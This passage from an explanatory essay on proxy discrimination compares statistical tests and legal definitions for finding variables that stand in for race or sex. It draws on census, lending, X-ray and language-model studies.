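| Rare trait | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

All three features exceed the threshold, but the pocket's correlation and AUC are close to what chance would give. The experiment was designed so that group members make up 91% of the pocket and 12% of the rest of the range, which puts about 45% of the group inside a tenth of the range. The correlation stays near zero because the pocket lies close to the middle, so members and non-members have almost the same average value. When Sharma raised the Bayes factor to 100, the correlation and AUC didn't change. So a low average correlation isn't enough to rule out a variable as a proxy.

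The older measures did better in the experiment than Sharma's summary suggests, which describes all five as struggling with rare and local proxies. Cramér's V, a measure of association between categories, missed the rare trait but was 0.57 for the pocket, a value few auditors would overlook. An auditor could also find such a pocket without a formal test, by plotting the group's share across the range.

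Sharma's test can also miss a pocket. When he set the Bayes factor to exactly 19, which put the true share right at the threshold, the average result fell short at 0.78. The pocket is visible partly because he used ten regions and it filled one of them. With five regions, the one containing the pocket would be only about 52% group members, and the feature would pass the test. A lender that chose its own regions could hide a proxy from the test by drawing them wide.

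### The test on census data

Sharma also applied the test to the UCI Adult dataset, which holds records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US Census and which researchers often use to try out fairness methods. Weerts and colleagues had already screened it with mutual information, on a scale from 0 to 1. Relationship to the householder had the highest score for sex, at 0.271, and country of birth had the highest score for race, at 0.094. Both scores are far below 1, yet almost everyone recorded as a husband was male and almost everyone recorded as a wife was female. Weerts and colleagues could see this only by counting the men and women in each relationship category.

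Sharma treated every value as a separate candidate and again set B at 19. For sex, the test picked out husbands, wives and private household workers. Women made up 94% of the private household workers. The table gives some of his results for race.

| Value | Group | Group's share of everyone | Group's share of people with the value | Threshold | Flagged? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
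| Born in the Philippines | Asian or Pacific Islander | 3.1% | 94.6% of 295 | 37.9% | Yes | 0.41 |
| Born in Japan | Asian or Pacific Islander | 3.1% | 57.6% of 92 | 37.9% | Yes | 0.14 |
| Born in Jamaica | Black | 9.6% | 92.5% of 106 | 66.8% | Yes | 0.13 |
| Born in the Dominican Republic | Other | 0.8% | 20.4% of 103 | 13.7% | Yes | 0.10 |
| Recorded as "Unmarried" | Black | 9.6% | 22.3% of 5,125 | 66.8% | No | 0.15 |
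| Born in the United States | White | 85.5% | 87.8% of 43,832 | 99.1% | No | 0.19 |

A cutoff on correlation could flag being born in the United States but miss being born in Jamaica. U.S. birth correlates with being white more strongly than Jamaican birth correlates with being Black, although U.S. birth barely changes the odds of a person's race and Jamaican birth makes it nearly certain. Mutual information has a similar weakness. Being born in the United States had higher mutual information with being Asian or Pacific Islander than being born in the Philippines did, because U.S. birth is only weak evidence against being in that group but applies to 90% of the people in the data.

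The test can miss values that apply to many Black people. The only values it flagged for Black people were Jamaica and Haiti, which together cover about 170 of the roughly 4,690 Black people in the data, or less than 4%. The test did not flag "Unmarried", which covers about 1,140, or nearly a quarter. If a model lowered the scores of everyone in that category, it would affect far more Black people than a penalty for being born in Jamaica, but most of the people it affected would not be Black. Which is worse depends on whether the auditor is worried about treating individuals by race or about the total effect on a group. A lender that relied on the test alone would overlook the total effect.

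Birth in the Dominican Republic raises a different doubt. Only 20% of people born there were in the "other" category, so guessing that someone born there belonged to it would usually be wrong. The test still flags the value because 20% is a high share for such a rare category. It is hard to say that a model could use this value as a stand-in for the group. A drawback of treating large and small groups equally is that a "proxy" for one of the smallest groups may identify mostly non-members.

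The numbers of people are also small. All 23 people born in Laos were Asian or Pacific Islander, and Weerts and colleagues questioned whether so few records could establish anything. Sharma left out values with fewer than 30 records.

### When race is itself an estimate

Lenders often have only imputed race, which weakens the test. If a region's applicants are mostly group members, errors in the estimates tend to pull the measured share down toward the base rate. In Sharma's example, half of the population belongs to the group, and the method gives members a probability of 0.9 and non-members 0.1. A region that is 95% group members then appears to be 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%. With B at 19, the threshold here is 95%, so the test would miss this region. Sharma therefore applies the same calculation to the threshold, which lowers it to 86% in this case.

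The correction assumes that errors in the imputed race are unrelated to the feature being tested. That assumption fails for zip code, the variable people most often call a proxy for race, because the usual method of imputing race uses the person's address. An auditor who wants to test zip code this way therefore needs to know at least some applicants' actual race.

### Adjusting a feature instead of removing it

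Lenders usually delete a feature that fails a proxy review, and lose whatever it contributed to the prediction. Sharma proposes altering it instead. He trains a second model to calculate a correction to each person's value from only the features that passed the test. Training rewards corrections that lower the highest group share and penalizes large ones. The training uses race, but the finished lending model doesn't. On artificial data, every flagged feature passed the test after adjustment. Those that were strong predictors kept between 68% and 90% of what they had added to the model's accuracy. Sharma doesn't claim that adjusted features satisfy discrimination law. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods, so it stands to gain if lenders adopt them.

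Variables that each pass a proxy test can still produce unequal results together. The law firm Relman Colfax, which monitored Upstart's lending model under an agreement with two advocacy groups, found no quantitative evidence that the variables in an earlier version were close proxies for race, but it did find disparities in approvals for Black applicants.

### Where a cutoff could come from

Sharma leaves the choice of B to the lender, and that choice can decide the outcome, as it does in his second example. In census data from California for 2018, "some other race" made up 11.7% of people overall and at least 29% of those without a high school diploma. Sharma set B at 3, which puts the threshold at 28%, and concluded that education was a proxy. At the B = 19 he used in his other examples, the threshold would have been 72%, and education would not have counted as a proxy.

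He suggests two ways to choose the number. The first is to borrow from the statistical literature on Bayes factors, where 3 is a conventional minimum for evidence worth reporting. But statisticians adopted that convention to judge how well data support a hypothesis, and it has no bearing on how much a lender may know about an applicant's race. The second is to measure features that reviewers have already accepted, such as credit scores, and use their Bayes factors as reference points. This at least ties the number to actual practice, but it assumes that those features deserved acceptance. A lender that set B just above the figure for credit scores would guarantee that credit scores pass.

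Lenders don't seem to share a common numerical threshold. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Emily Black, Miranda Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside specialists and regulators about how financial firms test for discrimination. One lawyer described looking for features that are "highly correlated with a prohibited basis", without saying how high that is, and a former regulator said that firms often sort variables into red, yellow and green lists. Sharma, discussing thresholds for proxies, quotes another participant's complaint that regulators have given "no concrete, crispy, guidance". That participant was talking about tests for disparate impact, so the remark is only indirect evidence about proxies.

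The same interviews suggest that companies might widely adopt an official cutoff for proxies. When the CFPB published a paper describing one method of imputing race, many companies took it as tacit approval and began to use the method. With a published cutoff, companies would also know exactly how much a variable could reveal about race before anyone objected.

California has come closest to writing such a cutoff into law, with rules on automated decisions in employment that took effect on 1 October 2025. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) defines a proxy as "A characteristic or category closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act." It doesn't specify how close the correlation must be, how to measure it, or which population to measure it in.

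The first version, in the California Civil Rights Council's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024), was even broader. It defined a proxy as "a technically neutral characteristic or category correlated with" a protected basis, which is very nearly the weak correlational definition. To support this definition, the Council quoted a White House document that used the word for attributes "highly correlated" with demographic features. The Council later added "closely" to its own definition.

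Worker advocates objected to the change. The California Employment Lawyers Association (2024) and six other groups wrote to the Council that "closely" was needlessly vague because the rules never specified how closely. But they did not want a numerical threshold, and they feared that even "correlated" might suggest that workers had to prove the relationship to a mathematical standard. They asked for "associated with" instead, which would have moved the definition back toward the weak one. The Council kept "closely correlated".

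The vagueness does less harm than it might, because calling something a proxy doesn't make it illegal in California. The rules prohibit employers from using a proxy "that discriminates" on a protected basis, and employers may raise the usual defenses. Both sides can use evidence about anti-bias testing, including whether it was done, how good it was and how recent it was. The courts will still have to decide what "closely" means, and they could reasonably read it in more than one way. If it refers to the correlation coefficient, the invented lender's zip code, at 0.70, is a proxy and being born in Jamaica, at 0.13, is not. The results are reversed if it refers to how strongly a variable's most revealing value points to one group, with a Bayes factor of 19 as the threshold.

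A precise number would remove that ambiguity, but Tschantz argues that requiring a minimum strength still makes for a weak definition, since it would count a genetic test for sickle cell disease as a proxy for race even when a doctor uses it to predict the disease. Any such cutoff also applies to only one variable at a time. The California advocates also asked the Council to cover "a combination of characteristics or categories", arguing that automated systems draw on very large pools of data and can infer a protected trait from several items together. The Council did not add those words, and the final definition still refers to a single characteristic or category.

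## How weak correlates combine to reveal race

Every column in a lender's files can pass any of these cutoffs while the columns together still make race easy to infer. Suppose ten yes/no traits are each 1.5 times as common among Black applicants as among white ones. Each trait then has a Bayes factor of 1.5, half the lowest threshold that Sharma used. But if the traits are unrelated within each racial group, their Bayes factors multiply. Someone with all ten has a combined Bayes factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which turns even odds of being Black into a 98% chance.

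Few applicants will have all ten traits. How much a combination reveals about applicants in general depends on how many variables it contains and how much they overlap.

### Adding up small differences

Suppose the lender has 100 numerical features, and on each one Black applicants average 0.2 standard deviations higher than white applicants. Each feature follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. Each feature alone has an AUC of about 0.56 and, if the groups are the same size, a correlation with race of 0.10. It would easily pass Sharma's test, because even the most revealing tenth of its values has a Bayes factor of only about 1.4.

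Now add the 100 features together to make one score. The gap between the group averages becomes 100 × 0.2 = 20. If the features are independent within each group, a person's high values on some of them partly cancel low values on others, so the standard deviation of the score is only √100 = 10. The groups are therefore 20/10 standard deviations apart, which is the same as

0.2√100 = 2.

For bell curves, the AUC is Φ(D/√2), where D is this separation and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. A separation of 2 gives an AUC of about 0.92. Guesses of race from the score would be right 84% of the time, nearly as often as guesses from the invented lender's zip code. Sharma's test would also flag the score, even though every variable in it passed, because the score's top tenth has a Bayes factor of about 90.

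Real features overlap. People with high incomes tend to have high savings and high credit limits, so the three columns partly repeat one another. If every pair of features has a correlation of ρ within each group, the separation of n features that each differ by d is

D = d√(n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

With ρ = 0.1, the 100 features have a separation of about 0.61 and an AUC of about 0.67. The gap between the averages is still 20, but the standard deviation of the score rises from 10 to 33 because the features now tend to be high or low together, so their variations cancel out less.

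| Number of features | AUC if ρ = 0 | AUC if ρ = 0.03 | AUC if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | Over 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

Weak correlates can thus add up to a strong signal, but redundancy limits how strong it gets. The fraction under the square root is the number of independent features that the whole set is equivalent to, and it can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, 100 features are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and a million to about ten. It is hard to say where a real database falls in the table. The median correlation of 0.03 in the children's data is a loose guide at best, since it ignores sign and mixes racial groups. Still, the signal does add up in practice. Bertrand and Kamenica's model guessed race far better from all the products and brands together than from any single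 one.

Overlap between features can also make race easier to recover. Suppose two features correlate at 0.9 within each group, and Black applicants average 0.2 standard deviations higher on one and 0.2 lower on the other. Subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share and leaves the racial difference, so the AUC rises from 0.56 for either feature alone to about 0.74.

A combination of variables can reveal race even when none of them does so alone. Suppose exactly half of each of two racial groups answers yes to each of two yes/no questions. In one group the two answers always match, and in the other they always differ. Neither answer is associated with race, but together they always identify it. Real data are rarely this neat, but the example shows that an auditor who checks one variable at a time can miss a proxy formed by a combination, even under the weak correlational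 definition, which seems to count every variable as a proxy.

### Searching inside a linear model

An auditor can measure what all the inputs jointly reveal by training a second model to predict race from them. That gives their capacity, but the lender's own model may not combine the inputs in the way that best reveals race. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, searched for combinations in the model's own arithmetic. Their method applies to models of the form

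Ŷ = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ,

where each X is an input and each β is the weight the model gives it.

Datta's earlier work had looked for proxies among the intermediate steps of a program. A sum has no natural intermediate steps, since a programmer can add the terms in any order. Yeom and colleagues therefore defined a component as any expression

P = α₁β₁X₁ + α₂β₂X₂ + … + αₙβₙXₙ,

where each α lies between 0 and 1. An α of 0 leaves a term out, an α of 1 includes all of it, and an α of 0.7 includes 70% of it. They allowed fractions because part of a term may combine with the others to make a stronger proxy than the whole term would.

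A component counts as a proxy if its association with race is at least ε and its influence is at least δ. Association is the square of the Pearson correlation, and influence is the variance of the component divided by the variance of the model's predictions. Yeom and colleagues recommended against setting either threshold much higher than 0.05. An association of 0.05 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22.

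With 90 inputs there are infinitely many components, so nobody can check them one by one. Yeom and colleagues made the search geometric by representing each variable as an arrow whose length is the variable's standard deviation. The more positively two variables correlate, the smaller the angle between their arrows. The components strongly associated with race are those whose arrows lie inside a cone around the arrow for race, or inside the opposite cone if the correlation is negative. The most influential component has the longest arrow in either cone.

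Finding the longest arrow exactly can be hard. Yeom and colleagues also solved an easier problem, a second-order cone program, which replaces the length of the component with the sum of the lengths of its parts. That sum is never shorter than the true length. If the sum is below the influence threshold, the model contains no proxy. If it is above the threshold, the model may still contain no proxy, so the auditor has to calculate the component's true influence. The searches took less than a second.

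They tried the method on the Communities and Crime data, which combine census and police figures for 1,994 American communities. They removed the columns that directly measure race and those with missing values, then trained a model to predict the rate of violent crime from the remaining 90 inputs. They used the difference between the Black and white percentages of each community's population as the protected attribute. The best single input had an association of 0.73 with this difference, while a component built from 58 of the 90 inputs had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. The two associations correspond to ordinary correlations of about 0.85 and 0.92.

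In this example, a combination of variables reveals racial makeup better than any single variable, but this doesn't show that weak variables add up to a strong one, because the best input was already very strong. The data also describe communities rather than individuals, and town averages often correlate much more strongly than the same facts about individuals. However, the inputs reveal racial makeup better than the 0.85 figure suggests. Each component can only shrink the crime model's weights, without changing their signs, whereas a model trained to predict race could use any weights.

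Yeom and colleagues also examined the Strategic Subject List, which Chicago police used to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting. They didn't have the model, so they trained a linear model on the same eight inputs, and it reproduced about 80% of the variation in the original scores. Among the 290,085 people they analyzed, the proxies for race were weak. Of the components they found with an association of at least 0.05, the most influential had an influence of less than 0.01. This may be partly because eight inputs offer far fewer combinations than 90.

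### How much strong proxies matter

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested how proxies affect fairness across seven datasets. They measured the proxies jointly by training a classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the other inputs and calculating its AUC. They wanted to give developers a "data bias profile", a short set of numbers for checking a dataset for signs of bias before training a model on it.

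They then corrupted the training data on purpose. For some members of the disadvantaged group who had a good outcome, they recorded a bad one, much as biased policing might add arrests to people's records. They trained models on the altered data and tested them on unaltered data. The table shows how the gap between groups changed when they altered all of the disadvantaged group's good outcomes. The gap is the difference in how often a model correctly predicts a good outcome for people who had one. (For the X-rays, the "good" outcome is a correct finding of disease, which leads to treatment.)

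| Data | Protected attribute | AUC for predicting it | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays | Sex | 0.998 | 1 point | 48 points |
| Communities and Crime | Race | 0.985 | 33 points | 67 points |
| Adult census records | Sex | 0.935 | 8 points | 55 points |
| COMPAS criminal records | Race | 0.694 | 17 points | 15 points |
| Folktables employment records | Race | 0.682 | 5 points | 9 points |

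The false records did the most harm where the proxies were strong. Strong proxies let a model identify the group whose records show the bad outcomes, so it learns to predict those outcomes for that group alone. With weak proxies, the model can't separate the groups well, so its predictions get worse for both and the gap changes little.

The datasets differ in many other ways, so comparing them isn't conclusive. Ceccon and colleagues provide better evidence from within a dataset. They repeatedly removed the input most correlated with the protected attribute and retrained the model. As the AUC for predicting the attribute fell, the false records widened the gap less.

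The evidence is weaker for race. Altering only 20% of the good outcomes, a more plausible level of error, didn't significantly widen the gap in any of the three datasets where race was the protected attribute. Strong proxies also don't necessarily produce unequal results by themselves. In the X-ray row, the images revealed sex almost perfectly, but the gap with the original records was 1 point.

### Why deleting variables one at a time often fails

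Deleting flagged variables, the usual response, can leave most of the signal in place. In the example with 100 independent features, deleting ten lowers the AUC for race only from 0.92 to 0.91, and deleting half still leaves 0.84. If the features correlate with each other at 0.1, deleting half lowers the AUC from 0.67 to 0.66. Redundancy limits how much the features reveal, but it also makes the signal harder to remove, since the remaining features contain most of the same information as the deleted ones.

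A retrained model can also shift weight onto the remaining columns. The invented lender's model relied on zip code after race was removed, and it could come to rely on other columns if zip code were removed too.

Yeom and colleagues found a similar pattern when they marked one variable as exempt, meaning the model could legitimately use it, and looked for proxies that didn't depend on it. In the Communities and Crime model, exempting any single variable made no significant difference, because related variables still formed proxies nearly as strong. That model also contained a component whose variance was 14.5 times that of the predictions, because other inputs canceled most of it. Deleting one of those inputs could undo some of this canceling, so an auditor can't assume that the deletion will reduce the racial gap.

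Deleting a column can work when it contains most of the information about the protected attribute. In the Chicago model, gang membership had the strongest association with race of the eight inputs. With it exempt, every remaining component had an association below 0.033. Ceccon and colleagues likewise found that removing the top correlate of marital status from the Adult data greatly reduced the gaps between married and unmarried people. Removing the top correlate of race from Folktables, where the proxies were already weak, barely changed the results. An auditor can distinguish these cases by measuring how well the remaining inputs jointly predict race after each deletion.

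### Recovering race from images and text

Auditors can't remove race from images or free text by deleting a column. In 2022, Judy Gichoya and colleagues showed that AI models could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, although doctors could not. Researchers have since found the same signal in general-purpose image models not trained to identify race.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared one such model with three radiologists on 480 X-rays. A simple classifier using the model's internal numbers identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while the radiologists did barely better than guessing.

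The newest results are similar. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, tested three encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of several hundred numbers. Simple classifiers recovered race from these lists with average AUCs of 0.68, 0.76 and 0.78. The 0.76 came from DINOv2, which is not specific to medicine.

Askari and Golnari then applied a procedure to two of the encoders meant to erase any information a linear model could use to identify race, sex or age. The AUCs of linear classifiers for race fell to 0.51 and 0.54, close to guessing. Small neural networks, which can also use curved patterns and interactions, still reached 0.59 and 0.67. An auditor who checked only with a linear classifier would have concluded that almost all the information about race had been removed.

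The signal seems to be spread across the whole image. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reviews earlier work in which a model could identify race from the counts of dark and light pixels, without any anatomy. In the paper's own experiment, hiding everything outside the lungs lowered the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.57 on X-rays from a hospital the model had not seen, and cropping the image to a box around the lungs lowered it to 0.59. On X-rays from the original hospital, both changes made almost no difference.

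The models can predict race without having found a biological marker of it. *RadDiff* (2026) attributes the predictions largely to non-biological differences between the groups' images. Sutariya and Petersen cite evidence that technical choices, such as the angle of the X-ray, contribute a good deal.

Text varies more. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested how well language models could guess the race of Florida voters. The sample had equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian people, so random guesses would be right 25% of the time. The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

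| Information given | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Surname | 69.7% |
| Surname and county | 76.0% |
| Full name | 82.8% |
| Full name and county | 83.8% |

Each extra item helps, but adding the county gains 6.3 points over a surname alone and only 1 point over a full name, probably because the full name already conveys much of the same information. A standard method of imputing race from surname and county was right 68.2% of the time. The best result Dasanaike reports, which also used details such as party registration, was 86.7%.

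A single social media post reveals much less. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg et al., 2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could infer survey respondents' race from one post each, averaging 92 characters. The model was right 79% of the time, which is no better than always guessing "white", because 79% of the respondents were white. It correctly identified 96% of the white respondents but only 17% of the Black ones. Newer models have since been released, so these results may understate what current models can infer. A person's whole posting history would give a model many more weak clues to combine.

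Longer documents may state a person's race outright as well as contain clues to it. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025), one internal feature of a Google language model distinguished Black from white patients' hospital discharge summaries with an AUC of 0.72. The feature responds to references to African-American ethnicity, so some of its success may come from summaries that state the patient's race.

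### A recoverable signal may go unused

All these figures measure how well race can be recovered. An auditor who recovers race from a model's internal numbers has trained a new classifier to find it, and the original model may never perform that calculation. Sutariya and Petersen make this point about X-rays, citing Ben Glocker and colleagues, who found that models trained to diagnose a disease encoded race about as strongly as a model trained on ordinary photographs. If learning to diagnose had led the models to rely on race, we might expect them to encode it more strongly.

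Askari and Golnari could test whether the models used race by comparing diagnoses before and after the erasure. Before it, the models wrongly called sick Black patients healthy more often than sick white patients, by 9.5 percentage points with one encoder and 10.6 with the other. Afterwards, the first gap fell to 4.4 points, though the uncertainty was too large to rule out no change, and the second fell to 9.6. These results don't rule out that the models used race, because some of the race signal survived the erasure.

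In a similar study, *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) found units inside three open language models that responded to racial cues, including indirect ones such as a patient's need for a Spanish interpreter. Reversing the units' effects changed some biased predictions, so the units contributed to those predictions, but much of the bias remained.

An outcome disparity doesn't show that a model has learned to use race. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, built 117 chest X-ray models on nine public encoders and tested them at two hospitals. False alarm rates differed significantly between racial groups in 107 of the models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The same pattern appeared with an untrained encoder whose settings were random. That encoder had learned nothing about race, but it could still pass on racial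 differences present in the images.

Conversely, a model that can't name a person's race may still treat racial groups differently. When Pagan and colleagues had three language models pick the best posts using only the text, all three picked Black authors' posts less often than their share of the pool would predict. Differences in topic, length and tone explained part of this gap. After adjusting for those differences, the gap remained statistically significant only for Claude, which identified few of the Black authors as Black.

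## Requiring that the model use the variable because of its link to race

Sickle cell disease is an inherited blood disorder, and a genetic test can show whether someone carries the gene variant that causes it. The variant is more common in some racial groups than in others, so the test result is evidence of a patient's race. Suppose 8% of Black patients and 0.3% of white patients carry it. A positive result then has a Bayes factor of about 27, which is above the threshold of 19 that Sharma mostly used, so his test would flag the result as a proxy for race. But a doctor who uses the result to predict the disease is using it to learn about the gene, not as a stand-in for race. Once the doctor has the result, knowing the patient's race adds almost nothing to the prediction.

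This is why Tschantz finds a minimum strength of association insufficient. Raising the threshold would exempt this gene variant, but doctors could just as properly use a variant distributed unevenly enough among races to exceed it. A threshold is based only on the association between P and race, not on Y, the outcome that the doctor is trying to predict.

One definition he cites, from Kraemer and colleagues, does consider the outcome. It counts P as a proxy for race only if race is more strongly associated with the outcome than P is. This exempts the sickle cell test, because the gene variant predicts the disease much better than race does. But a weak correlate of race that hardly predicts anything would still count, whether or not any model used it. Most other proposals add conditions about the model, starting with whether it uses the variable.

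### Adding influence

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, required both capacity and influence. They looked for the two properties in the steps of a program as well as in its inputs. A model has "proxy use" of race, in their terms, if the result of some step is strongly associated with race and changing that result can change the model's output. (Yeom and colleagues later adapted this condition to linear models.)

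They illustrated it with a bank that lends in four zip codes, two mostly white and two mostly Black. The bank also knows each applicant's level of interest in the loan, which is unrelated to race. The table shows three rules the bank might follow, assuming the zip codes are the same size and half of the applicants in each are very interested.

| Whom the bank refuses | Are refusals associated with race? | Proxy use of race? |
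|---|---|---|
| Everyone from the two mostly Black zip codes | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone from one mostly Black and one mostly white zip code | No | No |
| Very interested applicants from the mostly Black zip codes, and less interested ones from the mostly white zip codes | No | Yes |

Under the third rule, the bank refuses the Black applicants who most want a loan and hides this by approving those who are less likely to accept one. An auditor who compared approval rates would see no difference between the groups. Datta and colleagues would find the proxy because they examine the program's steps, one of which sorts applicants by whether their zip code is mostly Black or mostly white.

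Datta and colleagues also require a proxy and its target to predict each other, and the second rule shows why. Zip code predicts race here and affects the decision, so a definition that required prediction in only one direction would count it as a proxy, even though the bank groups the zip codes in a way unrelated to race. Datta and colleagues point out that a model with enough inputs can predict almost any protected attribute, so prohibiting everything that predicts race would rule out most machine learning.

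They measure the two-way association as

1 − (H(P|T) + H(T|P))/H(P, T),

where H(P|T) is the uncertainty that remains about P once we know T, H(T|P) is the reverse, and H(P, T) is the uncertainty about the pair. The result is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For the invented lender's zip code and race, it is 0.25. Now suppose the post office splits each zip code into ten smaller ones with the same racial makeup as before. The new codes predict race exactly as well as the old ones, but their association with race is only 0.08, because a person's race says little about which of the ten they live in. The step in the lender's model that separates north from south still scores 0.25, so the measure points the auditor to the part of the address that the model uses.

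They measure a step's influence by replacing its result for one applicant with the result for another applicant chosen at random, and calculating how often the decision changes. For the lender that refuses all southerners, the decision changes 50% of the time, because half of the replacements come from the other zip code.

These conditions still don't depend on why the model uses a variable. In the gym with separate locker rooms for men and women, the locker room and the member's sex predict each other perfectly. Tschantz imagines a model that predicts which exit a member would like to be picked up at. The model might well use the locker room because of its location, but it would still count as using a proxy for sex. The conditions handle the sickle cell test better, since its two-way association is only about 0.03 if the two groups are the same size. But the association is low because most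 Black patients don't carry the gene variant, and that has no bearing on whether the doctor is using the result properly.

Datta and colleagues' definition of proxy discrimination includes a "normative judgment oracle", a person or body that decides whether each proxy use is acceptable. In one trial, they removed gender from the records of 125 Japanese credit applicants and trained a decision tree on the remaining data. The tree first split applicants by whether they were jobless, and joblessness was more strongly associated with gender (0.020) than the model's decisions were (0.005). Datta and colleagues noted that a lender might be able to justify using joblessness. An auditor who applies their definition therefore still has to work out which of the cases it identifies resemble the sickle cell test.

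### Effects that run through other variables

An influence test changes one input and holds the others fixed. But changing one thing about a person often changes others. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) asked what would happen to the prediction if someone set P to a new value and everything that depends on P changed with it. Tschantz calls the resulting change in the prediction the total effect of P.

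Their approach needs a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to their direct effects. A proxy in this graph is any variable that race affects, directly or indirectly, and that we choose to label as a proxy because we think it should not affect the prediction. Examples include a person's name and the languages spoken at home. A model discriminates through the proxy if

Pr[Ŷ | do(P = p)] ≠ Pr[Ŷ | do(P = p′)]

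for some pair of values p and p′.

Suppose living in the southern zip code reduces a household's savings by $2,000, perhaps because car insurance costs more there. Suppose also that the lender's model lowers predicted risk by half a percentage point for every $1,000 in savings. The table compares two models the lender could use.

| Model | Effect of moving south, with savings held fixed | Effect through savings | Total effect |
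|---|---|---|---|
| Uses savings and ignores zip code | 0 | +1 point | +1 point |
| Uses savings and subtracts 1 point for southerners | −1 point | +1 point | 0 |

In the first model, zip code has no influence but does have a total effect. In the second, it has influence, but its total effect is zero because the model uses zip code to cancel its effect through savings. So neither condition implies the other. The example also shows that deleting a proxy may not remove its effect. Deletion is enough only if the proxy doesn't affect any of the remaining inputs.

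Kilbertus and colleagues derived the size of the correction for linear models. If each unit of P changes a feature X by β, and the model gives X a weight of λ, then P must have a weight of −λβ. They also defined a broader condition, "potential proxy discrimination", which requires only a path of arrows from race through a proxy to the prediction, even if the effects along different paths cancel out.

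The difficulty is knowing the causal graph. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) points out that the definition depends on a correct graph, and the lender's records alone may not be enough to determine it. Southern applicants might have $5,000 less in savings than northern ones, but living in the south might cause only $2,000 of that gap, while differences in family wealth between racial groups cause the rest. An auditor who attributed the whole gap to zip code would subtract 2.5 points for southerners instead of 1. Kilbertus and colleagues warn against this mistake, which arises because race affects both where people live and what they have saved.

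The requirement that a proxy be an effect of its target also excludes some obvious stand-ins. Tschantz gives the example of an employer who prefers applicants willing to gather shopping carts in order to avoid workers with high healthcare costs. Healthcare costs and willingness to gather carts are associated because both depend on a person's health, but neither causes the other.

The result of the sickle cell test has a total effect on the predicted disease, so the definition exempts it only if we choose not to label it a proxy. That choice depends on the same human judgment that Datta and colleagues left to their oracle.

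### Why influence barely shortens the list

An auditor who looks for variables that are at all associated with race and have any influence on the model may still find that nearly every variable qualifies. Tschantz notes that some learning methods use any feature that is even slightly associated with the outcome, given the other features. An ordinary regression gives a weight to every input, including useless ones. With 2,000 applicants, a standardized feature with no real connection to the outcome will typically get a weight of about 0.02.

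Methods that combine many models make this more likely. A random forest trains hundreds of decision trees on different samples of the data and subsets of the features. If a feature has a 1% chance of appearing in any one tree, it has a 99% chance of appearing in at least one tree of a 500-tree forest. Tschantz compares this to proxy fishing, because each tree is another chance to find that the model uses the feature.

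Requiring influence shortens the list of proxies when the model uses few variables. A bank that stores 1,000 facts about each customer but uses a scorecard with ten inputs has at most ten single-variable proxies under this condition. But a model that uses all 1,000 facts will probably have about 1,000, and an auditor would then have to rank them by influence, which again requires choosing a measure and a threshold. And if a feature has a large influence for good reasons, as the sickle cell test does, this ranking will put it near the top.

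### Being useful because of race

In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, the law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020) proposed a condition that addresses this problem. They treat proxy discrimination as a kind of disparate impact in which a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the decision-maker "at least in part" because it does so. This can happen because the decision-maker wants to harm the group, as when banks refused to lend in Black neighborhoods to avoid Black customers. It can also happen without anyone's knowledge if the protected attribute helps predict something the decision-maker legitimately wants to know.

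Their main example is a life insurer whose model charges members of a certain Facebook group more. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic testing for BRCA variants, which greatly increase the risk of some cancers. Its members are relatively likely to have a family history of those cancers. The model probably uses membership because it indicates a person's genetic risk, so membership is a proxy for genetic information.

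Most of the group's members are presumably Black, so most of the customers charged higher prices are probably Black. Prince and Schwarcz nevertheless conclude that membership is probably not a proxy for race. Membership would predict claims just as well among people of the same race, assuming that other variables, such as income and access to healthcare, explain any racial differences in life expectancy. A variable can therefore be a proxy for one protected attribute while being only correlated with another.

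Under this condition, the sickle cell test is not a proxy for race, as we would expect. The test detects the gene variant that causes the disease, so it would still predict the disease among patients of a single race. Likewise, the locker room would still predict a gym member's preferred exit if we looked only at women.

Prince and Schwarcz describe three reasons that a model might need a stand-in for a protected attribute:

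- The attribute may cause the outcome. The gene for Huntington's disease virtually guarantees that a person will develop it, so a model without access to genetic tests could make use of visits to a support group's website.
- The attribute may stand in for a cause that is hard to measure. Girls tend to drive more carefully than boys, and insurers have little direct data on how carefully people drive.
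- The attribute may stand in for a cause that someone could easily record. If a job requires tall people and the model has no data on height, it might infer applicants' sex from what they watch on Netflix.

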